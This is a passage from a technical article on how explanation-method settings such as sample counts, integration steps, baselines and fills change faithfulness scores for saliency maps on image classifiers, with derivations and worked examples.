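# How Hyperparameters Change the Faithfulness of Saliency Explanations Tested on Masked Inputs

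## Saliency maps, their settings, and tests on masked images

A saliency map is a set of scores, one for each pixel or region of an image, meant to show how much each part mattered to a classifier's output. An image classifier is a program, usually a neural network, that takes in a picture and returns a number for every class on its list, such as "goldfish" or "lighthouse". It computes these numbers using millions of learned weights, and a user can't see from them why "goldfish" came first. A saliency map, usually drawn as a heat map over the picture, is one attempt to explain this. Most methods that produce these maps are post-hoc, which means they analyse an existing model in a second step, without changing it (Samek, Montavon and colleagues, 2020, *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond*).

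Nearly all of these methods have settings (hyperparameters) that the user must choose, so two people who explain the same prediction with the same method can get different maps. No one can check which map is better against a right answer, because writing one down would require already knowing how the network decides. Researchers therefore test maps indirectly. They hide or keep the pixels that a map ranks highest, run the classifier again, and record how its output changes. They hope to measure faithfulness, which *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (Subhash, Chen and colleagues, 2022) defines as how well an explanation captures the true underlying behaviour of the model.

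### How the common methods work

The image is $x$, one of its pixels is $x_i$, and the classifier's output for the class in question is $f(x)$. Depending on the method, $f$ is either the class probability or the raw score from which the network computes that probability.

The gradient map is the simplest case:

$$M_i(x)=\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

The gradient at pixel $i$ measures how much the output would change if that pixel changed by a tiny amount. The calculation has almost no settings, but the user has to decide whether to keep the gradient's sign or take its absolute value. In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) found that absolute values gave clearer pictures on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They suggested this is because a dark ball on a bright background and a white ball on a dark one produce gradients of opposite sign. On handwritten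 digits, which are always white on black, the positive sign does carry meaning.

Gradients can also miss an input that matters. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a function of one input that rises from 0 to 1 as the input goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, although that input is responsible for the whole output.

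SmoothGrad deals with a different trouble, which is noise. The gradient can jump about between two images that look identical to a person, so Smilkov and colleagues average it over $n$ noisy copies of the image:

$$\hat M(x)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} M(x+\varepsilon_k),\qquad \varepsilon_k\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2)$$

The settings are the number of copies $n$, the noise level $\sigma$ and the random seed. Smilkov and colleagues recommend noise of 10 to 20 per cent of the range of pixel values and saw little change above 50 copies. They judged the maps by eye because they regarded numerical evaluation as an unsolved problem, so their advice doesn't address how maps score on masked images. The name SmoothGrad also covers two versions, one that averages the signed gradients and one that averages their absolute values. Sarpong and Commey (2026) use the absolute version in *Local Additive Feature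 Attribution*. For a pixel whose gradient flips between +1 and −1 from copy to copy, the signed average is about 0 and the absolute average is 1.

Integrated Gradients is the answer that Sundararajan and colleagues gave to the flat-function problem. It adds up gradients along a straight line from a baseline $x'$, a reference input that stands for missing information, to the image:

$$IG_i(x)=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial f\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

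In practice, a sum over $m$ steps approximates the integral, so the settings are $m$ and the baseline $x'$. The scores should add up to $f(x)-f(x')$, a property called completeness, so the user can check whether $m is large enough by comparing their sum with this difference. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the sum within 5 per cent of it.

No such check exists for the baseline. Sarpong and Commey give a small example with $f=x_1x_2$ at the point (1, 1). With the baseline (0, 0), each input gets a score of one half. With the baseline (1, 0), the first input gets 0 and the second gets 1. Both results satisfy completeness, but they attribute the change in $f$ from different starting points.

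Grad-CAM works inside the network. A convolutional layer holds a stack of feature maps $A^k$, each a coarse grid of activations. Grad-CAM weights every feature map by its average gradient, sums them, and discards negative values:

$$L(u)=\max\Big(0,\sum_k\alpha_k A^k(u)\Big),\qquad \alpha_k=\frac{1}{Z}\sum_u\frac{\partial f}{\partial A^k(u)}$$

Here $u$ is a position on the grid and $Z$ is the number of positions. The main setting is the layer, usually the last convolutional one. In ResNet-50, that layer has only 7×7 positions for a 224×224 image, so the software has to stretch 49 numbers over about 50,000 pixels.

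Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts from the output score and passes it back layer by layer until it reaches the pixels. One common rule for the step from a neuron $k$ to the neurons $j$ below it is

$$R_j=\sum_k\frac{a_j\,(w_{jk}+\gamma w^+_{jk})}{\sum_{j'}a_{j'}\,(w_{j'k}+\gamma w^+_{j'k})}\,R_k$$

where $a_j$ is an activation, $w_{jk}$ a weight, $w^+_{jk}$ its positive part and $R$ the share of the score, called relevance. Leaving aside the network's constant (bias) terms, the total stays the same from layer to layer. A larger $\gamma$ favours positive contributions. Another rule adds a small constant $\epsilon$ to the denominator to keep it away from zero. The user chooses a rule and a constant for each layer, and the reference works do not fully agree on how: Samek and colleagues recommend the $\gamma$ rule for the lower convolutional layers, while Sarpong and Commey describe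 it as a rule for the upper ones.

The remaining four methods never need the network's insides to define a score. They alter the image and watch the output. Sliding-patch occlusion covers one square $p$ at a time with a baseline, often plain grey, and records the drop:

$$R_p=f(x)-f(x\text{ with patch }p\text{ covered})$$

Occlusion's settings are the patch size, the stride (how far the patch moves each time) and the baseline. Published comparisons use quite different values. Samek and colleagues used 32×32 patches with a stride of 16, which gives 169 positions on a 224×224 image if the patch stays inside the frame. *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) used 64×64 patches with a stride of 8, which gives 441.

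LIME cuts the image into superpixels, which are patches of similar colour, switches random subsets of them off, and fits a simple model $g$, usually linear, to the classifier's responses:

$$\min_g\sum_z\pi(z)\,\big(f(x_z)-g(z)\big)^2+\Omega(g)$$

Here $z$ lists which superpixels are on, $x_z$ is the altered image, $\pi$ gives more weight to images close to the original, and $\Omega$ penalises complicated models. The fitted coefficients are the saliency scores. The user sets the number of samples (1,000 in the comparison by Petsiuk and colleagues), the segmentation, the weighting $\pi$, the penalty $\Omega$, the baseline for switched-off regions and the random seed.

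RISE, the method that Petsiuk and colleagues proposed, multiplies the image by $N$ random masks and averages the masks, weighting each one by the classifier's output:

$$S_i=\frac{1}{pN}\sum_{k=1}^{N} f(x\odot M_k)\,M_k(i)$$

Each mask starts as a small grid of zeros and ones, where each cell is one with probability $p$. The program enlarges the grid smoothly to image size and shifts it by a random amount. Petsiuk and colleagues used a 7×7 grid and $p=0.5$ throughout, and empirically chose 4,000 masks for the VGG-16 network and 8,000 for ResNet-50. The small grid limits the number of possible masks and avoids the sharp edges that pixel-by-pixel masking would create.

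Meaningful Perturbation searches for a single good mask instead of averaging many random ones. Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, look for the smallest region whose removal destroys the class score. With $m=1$ meaning "keep" and $m=0$ meaning "remove", they minimise

$$\lambda_1\lVert 1-m\rVert_1+\lambda_2\sum_u\lVert\nabla m(u)\rVert_\beta^\beta+\mathbb E_\tau\big[f(\Phi(x_\tau,m))\big]$$

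The first term keeps the removed area small, the second keeps the mask smooth, and the third is the class score after removal, averaged over small random shifts $\tau$. The operator $\Phi$ removes parts of the image by blurring them or replacing them with noise or a constant colour. The method has about ten numerical settings. Fong and Vedaldi's defaults include $\lambda_1=10^{-4}$, $\lambda_2=10^{-2}$, $\beta=3$, a learning rate of 0.1, 300 iterations and a 28×28 mask enlarged eightfold. Although removal is an operation on the image, the method uses the network's gradients to search for the mask.

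*Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) places these last four methods in a family of 26 that all simulate removing features. According to the paper, three choices define each method: how it removes features, which model behaviour it explains, and how it summarises each feature's influence. Tests on masked images also remove features, so a study may use a grey square both in the method that makes the map and in the test that evaluates it. Many papers call both the "baseline". Here, "baseline" refers only to the replacement used inside the method, and "fill" refers to whatever replaces hidden pixels in the test.

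### Three groups of settings

Suppose a researcher wants to explain why ResNet-50 labels a 224×224 photograph "goldfish", and then to test the explanation. She picks RISE with 8,000 masks, a 7×7 grid, a 0.5 probability of keeping each grid cell, and a random seed. With these explanation settings, RISE produces a map of 50,176 scores, one per pixel.

To test a map, she first has to turn it into a mask, and the choices she makes in doing so are called mask settings. She might keep the top 20 per cent of pixels, which is 10,035 of them, and make the mask binary, so that every pixel is either fully kept or fully hidden. She could instead use a score threshold, or a soft mask that dims pixels according to their scores.

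She also has to choose the test settings. She can fill the other 40,141 pixels with black, the mean colour, blur, noise, or a plausible patch generated by another program. She can record the probability of "goldfish" or only whether the answer is still right. If she hides pixels gradually, she must also choose how many to change per step.

The final score depends on all three stages. Replacing a black fill with a blurred one will probably change the score even though the map is the same. The map can also change without affecting the score, if the ranking of its pixels stays the same.

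Some choices fall between the groups. Smilkov and colleagues recommend capping extreme gradients at the 99th percentile so that a few bright pixels do not turn the rest of the picture black. This is harmless for display, but in a test that hides the highest-scoring pixels first, it ties the top 500 or so, and an arbitrary rule must decide their order. Taking absolute values changes the ranking more, since it can move a pixel from the bottom to the top.

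Subhash and colleagues hold that explanations should ideally be insensitive to the hyperparameters used to generate them. Sarpong and Commey argue that no attribution method is free of assumptions, and that using a different baseline means asking a different question. Each position seems right for some settings. Sample counts and path steps approximate a fixed quantity, so any difference between maps made with 50 and 5,000 samples is error that more computing removes. A baseline, patch size or layer helps define the quantity, so more computing will not make maps from two baselines agree, and it would be a mistake to insist that they do.

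### Keep tests, hide tests and curves

The simplest masked-input tests use one mask. In a keep test, the researcher covers everything except the marked region with the fill. If the classifier still gives its original answer, the region was enough to produce it. In a hide test, the researcher covers only the marked region, and the score should fall if the map is good.

Tests on text use other names for the same two ideas. Subhash and colleagues, who credit both to DeYoung and colleagues, write them as

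$$\text{comprehensiveness}=|f(x)-f(x_{\text{hide}})|,\qquad \text{sufficiency}=|f(x)-f(x_{\text{keep}})|$$

Higher comprehensiveness is better. For sufficiency, confusingly, lower is better, because the kept words should reproduce the original output.

Testing with a single mask requires a somewhat arbitrary choice of how much of the image to keep. Deletion and insertion curves avoid this choice by covering the full range. For the deletion score, Petsiuk and colleagues start from the full image and set pixels to zero in batches, highest-ranked first, until none are left. They record the class probability at the start and after each batch. The score is the area under the curve of probability against the fraction of pixels removed, and lower is better. For the insertion score, they start from a blurred copy of the image and restore the original pixels in the same order, and higher is better.

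Petsiuk and colleagues used different fills deliberately. They found that blurring a small region hardly hides it, because a good classifier can infer the missing content from the surroundings. They also found that pasting real pixels onto a plain canvas creates sharp edges that can look like objects not in the image.

A made-up example shows how to read the scores. Suppose the probability of "goldfish" falls like this as pixels disappear under two different maps:

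| Fraction of pixels hidden | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability, map A | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| Probability, map B | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.00 |

The area is a sum of strips 0.2 wide, each as tall as the average of its two ends. That is the same as counting the two end values at half weight and the rest in full. For map A:

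$$0.2\times\Big(\tfrac{0.90+0.00}{2}+0.50+0.20+0.10+0.05\Big)=0.2\times1.30=0.26$$

Map B scores 0.53, so map A does better. The area also depends on where the curve starts. If the classifier had been half as confident at every point, map A would have scored 0.13 with the same pixel ranking. Deletion scores from different classifiers are therefore not directly comparable.

Real scores lie closer together than these. Petsiuk and colleagues reported the following averages on ImageNet:

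| Method | Deletion, ResNet-50 | Deletion, VGG-16 | Insertion, ResNet-50 | Insertion, VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RISE | 0.1076 | 0.0980 | 0.7267 | 0.6663 |
| LIME | 0.1217 | 0.1014 | 0.6940 | 0.6167 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.1232 | 0.1087 | 0.6766 | 0.6149 |
| Sliding patch | 0.1421 | 0.1158 | 0.6618 | 0.5917 |

On ResNet-50, the deletion scores of the best and worst methods differ by about 0.035. On VGG-16, RISE leads LIME by 0.0034, and the standard deviation of RISE's score over three runs was 0.0025. Each competing method also ran with only one configuration, such as the 64×64 patch or the 1,000 LIME samples. The table therefore ranks four methods at particular settings, and changing a setting could reorder them if it shifted a deletion score by 0.01 or 0.02.

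Other papers name the same curves by the order in which pixels are hidden. "Most relevant first" is the deletion order, which Samek and colleagues call pixel-flipping. "Least relevant first" hides the lowest-ranked pixels first, and a good map should keep the score high for as long as possible. This is insertion in reverse, because hiding the bottom 80 per cent of pixels leaves the same image as restoring the top 20 per cent on a background of fill. The areas under the two curves are equal when the fill and the steps are the same, so a least-relevant-first curve with a black fill will not match an insertion curve with a blurred one.

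### What the tests are meant to show

Masking tests are an alternative to judging a map by whether it looks sensible to a person. An older method checked whether the highlighted pixels fell inside a box that a person had drawn around the object. Petsiuk and colleagues object that a classifier may recognise a car partly by the road under it. A map that marks the road would then be correct, but the older method would count it as a mistake. Masking the road and rerunning the classifier tests whether the classifier relied on it.

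Hiding the marked region and keeping only that region measure different things. Fong and Vedaldi distinguish a "deletion game", whose goal is to remove enough evidence to stop recognition, from a "preservation game", whose goal is to find the least evidence that sustains it. If a photograph shows two goldfish, either of which is enough for the label, a map that marks only one of them passes the keep test and fails the hide test. The classifier did use the marked fish, but the map left out the other one.

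A harder problem is that a masked image may be out-of-distribution, meaning unlike the images the classifier was trained on, so the classifier's output may not be informative. Training photographs seldom contain black patches with jagged edges. If the score drops after masking, the cause may be the missing evidence or the unfamiliar look of the image. Sundararajan and colleagues raised this problem in 2017 and could find no empirical test that separated the effects of altering the data from faults in the model or the explanation method. An unfamiliar image can also raise a score. Petsiuk and colleagues point out that an oval patch of real pixels on a plain canvas may lead a classifier to predict "balloon" with high confidence.

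Samek and colleagues saw a related case with Integrated Gradients. In their pixel-flipping test, its curve fell fastest at the start and then levelled off. One photograph of a Greater Swiss Mountain dog lost most of its class score after they removed 10 per cent of its pixels, though it looked almost intact to a person. They had filled the removed pixels with simple inpainting to avoid visible damage. They concluded that the method had in effect built an adversarial example, an image altered just where the network is most easily upset, without identifying the whole pattern behind the label. Their version of the method took five steps from each of five random starting points near black, while its inventors advise 20 to 300 steps. They did not report whether more steps would have changed the curve.

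## What theory predicts about sample counts, path steps and baselines

Arithmetic alone explains some of the effect of taking five path steps instead of 50 and much of the effect of using too few masks in RISE. Standard results give the size of the error in both cases. For a linear classifier, a few lines of algebra show that the baseline that matches the fill will score best on a masked-input test.

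### Why the error falls with the square root of the sample count

RISE, SmoothGrad and LIME all estimate averages from random draws. Let $Y_1,\dots,Y_N$ be what $N$ independent draws contribute to one pixel's score, each with variance $s^2$. Variances of independent quantities add, and dividing a sum by $N$ divides its variance by $N^2$, so

$$\mathrm{Var}\Big(\frac1N\sum_{k=1}^{N}Y_k\Big)=\frac{N s^2}{N^2}=\frac{s^2}{N}$$

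The typical error is the square root of this, $s/\sqrt N$, so halving the error takes four times as many draws, and cutting it to a tenth takes 100 times as many. For SmoothGrad, $Y_k$ is the gradient at the $k$th noisy copy. For RISE, it is the classifier's score on the $k$th masked image, multiplied by the mask's value at the pixel and divided by $p$.

LIME fits a regression, so the link to averages is less direct. Garreau and Mardaoui (2021), in *What Does LIME Really See in Images?*, prove that its coefficients settle around a limit as the sample count grows. If every sample has the same weight, the limit for superpixel $j$ is

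$$\beta_j=2\big(\mathbb E[f\mid z_j=1]-\mathbb E[f]\big)$$

LIME keeps each superpixel with probability one half, so its coefficient for a superpixel equals the model's average score with that superpixel on minus the average with it off. RISE's score for a region is $\mathbb E[f\mid z_j=1]$, the average with the region on. The two methods would therefore rank regions identically, given unlimited samples, equal weights and the same regions, masks and baseline. Any gap between their deletion scores comes from those settings or from noise.

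Formal bounds have the same square-root form. For SmoothGrad, Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021), in *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*, show that the error stays below $\epsilon$ with probability at least $1-\delta$ if

$$n\ge C\Big(\frac{G}{\epsilon}\Big)^2\ln\frac{d}{\delta}$$

where $G$ is the largest gradient, $d$ the number of inputs and $C$ a constant. Solving for $\epsilon$ gives an error proportional to $1/\sqrt n$, and image size enters only through a logarithm.

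The LIME bound of Garreau and Mardaoui also contains $1/\epsilon^2$, but multiplies it by $d^7e^{4/\nu^2}$, where $d$ is now the number of superpixels and $\nu$ the width of the weighting function. With 100 superpixels and the default width of 0.25, that factor is about $6\times10^{41}$, while the default sample count is 1,000. *GLIME* (2023) gives a bound with a factor of $2^{4d}$, which is larger still. Because these are worst-case guarantees, they show how the error shrinks as samples are added but don't help in choosing a sample count. In Garreau and Mardaoui's own runs on a handwritten digit, 1,000 samples gave results close to the predicted limit. Agarwal and colleagues also needed far fewer samples than their theory requires.

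Segmentation affects how many samples LIME needs. Garreau and Mardaoui study a detector that outputs 1 only if every pixel of a shape is lit. When the shape spans $p$ superpixels, each gets a coefficient of about $1/2^{p-1}$, so each piece of a shape cut into four gets only about 1/8. The noise in the estimated coefficients also shrinks, but more slowly. A variance calculation with equal weights shows that each further cut at least doubles the number of samples needed to tell a piece of the shape from an irrelevant superpixel.

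SmoothGrad's noise level $\sigma$ determines its limiting map, which the estimate approaches as the sample count grows. Agarwal and colleagues prove that this map differs between two nearby images by at most $G/(2\sigma)$ times the distance between them, so more noise makes the map smoother. They also prove that SmoothGrad and a continuous version of LIME have the same limit when both use the same Gaussian noise.

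### Which errors can change a deletion score

A deletion score depends only on the order of the pixels, so doubling every value in the map or adding 5 to each does not change the score.

Suppose pixel A has a higher true score than pixel B, and the estimates carry errors $e_A$ and $e_B$. The order flips only if

$$e_B-e_A>S_A-S_B$$

An error that both pixels share cancels. A flip within one batch also does nothing, because both pixels disappear at the same moment.

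If the classifier's output is a plain sum, hiding pixel $i$ always lowers it by the same amount $D_i$. Hiding two neighboring pixels in the ranking in the wrong order then raises the sum of outputs, which is the area under the curve, by the gap between their drops. For example, with drops of 3 and 1 and a starting output of 4, hiding the pixel with the larger drop first gives outputs of 1 and 0, while the wrong order gives 3 and 0, so the sum is 2 higher. With more pixels, the extra area is the sum of the gaps over all misordered pairs.

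Noise mostly misorders features with nearly equal attributions, and swapping these barely worsens the deletion score. With $N$ draws, noise is likely to misorder pairs whose attributions differ by up to roughly $s/\sqrt N$. If these differences are spread evenly near zero, the number of such pairs falls as $1/\sqrt N$, and so does the average penalty for misordering each one. The total penalty then falls as $1/N$, faster than the error in the map, so a deletion score may settle while the map is still visibly noisy.

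In this simple case, the penalty is never negative if the true map gives the best order, so averaging over thousands of images won't remove it. Petsiuk and colleagues ran RISE three times on ResNet-50 with 8,000 masks and found a standard deviation of only 0.0005 in the average deletion score. The average is repeatable, but 8,000 masks may still be too few, because any penalty from using that number would be present in all three runs. In a real network, the pixels interact and the true map may not give the best order, so a random flip can also improve the score.

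### How many masks RISE needs to separate two regions

Take two regions, A and B, whose true RISE scores differ by 0.01. Over random masks the classifier's score has a mean $\mu$ of 0.6 and a standard deviation $\sigma_f$ of 0.2, and the keep probability is 0.5. Mask $k$ adds the following to the estimated difference, before averaging:

$$Z_k=\frac{f_k\,\big(M_k(A)-M_k(B)\big)}{p}$$

This is zero when the mask keeps both regions or hides both. One region is kept and the other hidden with probability $2p(1-p)$, and then $Z_k$ is plus or minus $f_k/p$. If the score is nearly independent of what happens to A and B,

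$$\mathrm{Var}(Z_k)\approx(\mu^2+\sigma_f^2)\,\frac{2p(1-p)}{p^2}=(0.36+0.04)\times2=0.8$$

To make the gap of 0.01 equal to two standard errors, the standard error has to be 0.005:

$$\sqrt{0.8/N}=0.005\quad\Rightarrow\quad N=32{,}000$$

That is four times the 8,000 masks Petsiuk and colleagues used for ResNet-50, and it is the count for just one of the 1,176 pairs of cells in a 7×7 grid.

The calculation assumes that the masks are independent, which is true in RISE. It also assumes that each mask keeps or hides A independently of B. This is reasonable for regions far apart, but RISE makes each mask by enlarging and shifting a small grid, so neighbouring pixels dim together. If their mask values have correlation $\rho$, the variance is multiplied by $1-\rho$, though the true gap between neighbours is usually smaller too. Enlarged masks are also partly transparent at cell edges, which lowers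 the variance a little. The calculation further assumes that the score hardly depends on A and B. This fails if one of them determines the prediction, but the gap is then large enough to detect with fewer than 32,000 masks.

Measurements broadly agree with the theory. *Evaluating Input Perturbation Methods for Interpreting CNNs and Saliency Map Comparison* (2021) counted only 389 of 1,000 ImageNet images as converged with up to 32,768 masks. If noise variance falls as $1/N$, a correlation of 0.06 between maps from two independent sets of 32 masks should rise to about 0.67 with 1,024 masks per set. *GeoXplain* (2026) measured about 0.68 on weather models.

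Most of the noise in the example has an avoidable source. RISE divides by $pN$, the number of masks expected to keep a pixel, and the actual number varies. Suppose 4,040 of 8,000 masks keep A, 3,960 keep B, and the classifier's score is 0.6 every time. RISE gives A a score of $0.6\times4040/4000=0.606$ and B a score of 0.594. The difference of 0.012 is larger than the real gap in the example, and it comes entirely from the counts. Dividing by the actual count gives 0.6 for both:

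$$\hat S_i=\frac{\sum_k f_k\,M_k(i)}{\sum_k M_k(i)}$$

To a first approximation, the noise now comes from $f_k-\mu$ instead of $f_k$. The mean drops out of the variance, which falls to $\sigma_f^2\times2=0.08$, and 3,200 masks are enough. Assuming roughly normal errors, the chance of ranking A and B the wrong way round is:

| Masks | Standard error, expected count | Chance of wrong order | Standard error, actual count | Chance of wrong order |
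|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,200 | 0.0158 | 26% | 0.0050 | 2% |
| 8,000 | 0.0100 | 16% | 0.0032 | 0.1% |
| 32,000 | 0.0050 | 2% | 0.0016 | almost 0 |

Survey statisticians know the two versions as the Horvitz–Thompson and Hájek estimators. *Worth Weighting?* (2017) notes that the Hájek version is biased but often has the smaller mean squared error. According to *Optimal Control Variates for Survey Sampling and Causal Inference* (2026), it usually has the lower variance too. RISE is a favourable case because every pixel has the same keep probability. With binary masks, the Hájek version reduces the first-order variance of a single score by $S_i^2(1-p)/p$ per mask, which can't be negative. The size of the reduction depends on the scores, and with a mean of 0.1 instead of 0.6, the variance in the example would fall only from 0.1 to 0.08. LIME gets a similar benefit automatically because its regression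 has an intercept that absorbs the mean.

A user can also test the ranking directly instead of fixing a sample count in advance. *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings* (2024) does this for LIME and for SHAP, a related method that averages a feature's effect over many subsets of the others. On a tabular dataset of credit applicants, with a 5 per cent error rate, its procedure could not verify even the top-ranked SHAP feature for more than a quarter of the inputs.

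### Path steps and the completeness check

With a fixed baseline, Integrated Gradients has no random error. Its error comes from replacing an integral with a sum. Sundararajan and colleagues take the gradient at the right-hand end of each of $m$ equal steps:

$$IG_i\approx(x_i-x'_i)\,\frac1m\sum_{k=1}^{m}\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\Big(x'+\frac km(x-x')\Big)$$

Their function $f(x)=1-\max(0,1-x)$, which rises and then goes flat, shows how the number of steps affects the estimate. With a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, the true attribution is $f(2)-f(0)=1$. The gradient is 1 below $x=1$ and 0 above it. Five steps place points at 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2.0. Two of these have gradient 1, so the estimate is $2\times2/5=0.8$. With 50 steps, 24 points are below 1 and one is exactly at the kink, $x=1$, where software usually sets the gradient to 0, so the estimate is $2\times24/50=0.96$. Six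 steps give 0.67, which is worse than five, because one of the six points is also at the kink.

For a smooth integrand $g(\alpha)$, *Riemann Sum Optimization for Accurate Integrated Gradients Computation* (2024) derives an approximate upper limit on the error of a sum over steps of any size:

$$|\text{error}|\lesssim\frac12\sum_k|g'(\alpha_k)|\,(\alpha_{k+1}-\alpha_k)^2$$

With $m$ equal steps, the squared step sizes add up to $m \times 1/m^2 = 1/m$, so the error falls as $1/m$. A kink adds an error of at most $1/m$ times the size of the jump in the gradient, so the rate is the same. Ten times as many steps cut the error roughly tenfold, whereas sampling would need 100 times as many draws for the same reduction. By default, Captum, a library for explaining neural networks, uses 50 unequally spaced points set by the Gauss–Legendre rule, which is very accurate for smooth functions but loses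 much of that advantage at kinks.

The completeness check works because of the chain rule. Adding up the integrands for all pixels gives the rate at which the output changes along the path:

$$\sum_i(x_i-x'_i)\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}=\frac{d}{d\alpha}f\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)$$

Its integral from 0 to 1 is $f(x)-f(x')$, so any difference between that value and the sum of the computed attributions is numerical error, as *A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs* (2026) proves.

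The check covers only the total, and errors in individual pixels can cancel. Call the flat function $h$ and consider

$$f(x)=h(x_1)-h(x_2)+0.9\,x_3$$

at the input (2, 2, 1), with a baseline of zeros. The true attributions are 1, −1 and 0.9. Five steps give 0.8, −0.8 and 0.9. Both sets add up to 0.9, so the completeness gap is exactly zero, yet the five-step map ranks the third input above the first. With a zero fill, hiding inputs in the correct order gives outputs of −0.1, −1 and 0. The five-step order gives 0, −1 and 0, a slightly worse result from a map that passed the check perfectly.

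*Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* (2026) reports a similar pattern in practice, using the same kind of integral to divide an output among paths through a network. On 1,012 images of the digit 3, the completeness error was already below 1 per cent of the output change at 8 steps. The top-ranked paths took more steps to settle. By 64 steps, their overlap with the top-ranked paths from a 512-step run had passed 0.9 for the vast majority of images.

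The number of steps needed depends on the model. In a weather model, *GNN-VIEW* (2026) accounted for 99.42 per cent of a change in predicted temperature with 4 steps and 99.99 per cent with 64. Language models needed many more. *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025) settled on 500 steps for three of them and 1,000 for a fourth. Sundararajan and colleagues used 100 to 1,000 for a translation system, which they described as highly nonlinear. The right number also varies between inputs to the same model, and *The Impact of Integration Step on Integrated Gradients* (Makino, Asazuma and colleagues, 2024) advises setting it separately for each input.

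*GNN-VIEW* also compares each map with one made from twice as many steps. This is the more relevant check for a deletion test, especially if the user compares pixel order instead of raw values.

### Baselines and fills in a linear classifier

A linear classifier, $f(x)=\sum_i w_ix_i+c$, shows how the best-scoring baseline depends on the fill. Hiding pixel $i$ with fill $b$ changes its contribution from $w_ix_i$ to $w_ib$, so the output drops by

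$$D_i=w_i(x_i-b)$$

Take three pixels with weights $w=(4,1,2)$ and brightness $x=(0.2,0.9,0.5)$, and leave out the constant $c$. The last two columns give the area under the deletion curve, with the raw output in place of the probability, for two orders of hiding the pixels:

| Fill | Drop, pixel 1 | Drop, pixel 2 | Drop, pixel 3 | Area, order 3-2-1 | Area, order 2-3-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
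| Black, $b=0$ | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.28 | 1.32 |
| Grey, $b=0.4$ | −0.8 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 2.42 | 2.32 |

The best map ranks pixel 3 first with a black fill and pixel 2 first with a grey fill, even though the classifier and the image are the same in both rows. Pixel 1 has the largest weight, but it is darker than the grey, so covering it with grey raises the output.

Hiding pixels in order of their drops, largest first, is always best here. After $k$ steps the output is $f(x)$ minus the sum of the first $k$ drops, so this order keeps the curve as low as possible at every step. It is therefore also best for any score that rises with the output, such as the probability in a two-class model. With more classes, hiding a pixel also changes the other classes' outputs, so this order is no longer guaranteed to be best for probabilities.

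The gradient of a linear classifier is $w_i$ everywhere, so Integrated Gradients gives

$$IG_i=w_i(x_i-x'_i)$$

and a single step is exact. If the baseline $x'$ equals the fill $b$, then $IG_i=D_i$. The map lists the very drops that the test will produce, so its order is optimal by construction. One-pixel occlusion with the same baseline gives the same numbers. With enough masks, RISE gives $(1-p)D_i$ plus a constant, which is the same order again.

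Suppose a researcher tries 20 baselines for Integrated Gradients and keeps the one with the best deletion score. For a linear classifier, no baseline can score better than the value the test uses to fill deleted pixels, and another baseline can tie with it only if it ranks the pixels equally well. She will therefore end up with the fill she chose for the test, whether that was black or grey.

The baseline and the fill can also match by accident. According to Captum's *Integrated Gradients* page, the library uses a baseline of zero unless the user supplies another, and the original deletion test also fills with zero. Even then, the two zeros may be different colours. Many programs subtract the mean colour from an image before passing it to the network. A zero inserted before that step is black, but one inserted after it is the mean colour.

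The original insertion test starts from a blurred image instead. For a linear classifier, the best deletion order ranks pixels by $w_ix_i$, while the best insertion order ranks them by $w_i$ times the difference between the pixel and its blurred version. In general, no single baseline is optimal for both tests.

### Two propositions about zero fill and added noise

In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024) formalize this kind of reasoning in two propositions about linear classifiers. They call the fill the "baseline function".

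Their first proposition concerns a zero fill. Four methods minimise the deletion score: Integrated Gradients, occlusion, RISE and Gradient-Input, which multiplies each pixel by its gradient. With zero baselines, all four rank pixels by $w_ix_i$. This agrees with the formula for $D_i$ when $b=0$. (Their expression for Integrated Gradients has a stray factor of one half, which would break completeness but leaves the ranking alone.)

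The second concerns a test that "hides" a pixel by adding random noise to it instead of replacing it. The pixel changes from $x_i$ to $x_i+\xi$, where $\xi$ is uniform between 0 and 1. Picard and colleagues conclude that the plain gradient and SmoothGrad, which both rank pixels by $w_i$, minimise the deletion score in this test.

That conclusion has the wrong sign. The noise averages one half, so hiding pixel $i$ changes the output by $+w_i/2$ on average, and the expected drop is

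$$D_i=w_i\big(x_i-(x_i+\tfrac12)\big)=-\tfrac12w_i$$

The pixel with the smallest weight gives the largest drop, so the best order is from smallest weight to largest. Ranking by the gradient gives the reverse, the worst possible order. In the three-pixel example, the output starts at 2.7. Hiding pixels in gradient order gives average outputs of 4.7, 5.7 and 6.2, while the opposite order gives 3.2, 4.2 and 6.2.

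The mistake is in the last step of the appendix proof. Up to a constant, the expression to minimise is $\sum_i(d-i+1)\,w_{u_i}$, where $u_i$ is the $i$th pixel hidden. The multiplier is largest for the first pixel, so the smallest weight should go first, but the proof puts the largest first. The zero-fill proof ends in the same way and reaches the right answer only because a second mistake cancels this one. Its multipliers should be $i-1$, since a pixel hidden at step $i$ still contributes to the $i-1$ outputs before that step, but the proof uses $d-i+1$.

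The second proposition would be correct if the test subtracted the noise. If the noise averaged zero, all orders would score the same on average. The correction also applies to the insertion version of the result, where restoring a pixel removes the noise and lowers the output by $w_i/2$ on average. The broader claim of Picard and colleagues still holds, since the best order follows $w_ix_i$ under one fill and $-w_i$ under the other. They also report that, on deep networks, the rankings of methods change with the fill.

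### Matching the baseline to the fill in other models

Real networks are not linear, and a matched baseline does not guarantee the best score in them. Consider

$$f(x)=\max(x_1,x_2)+0.4\,x_3$$

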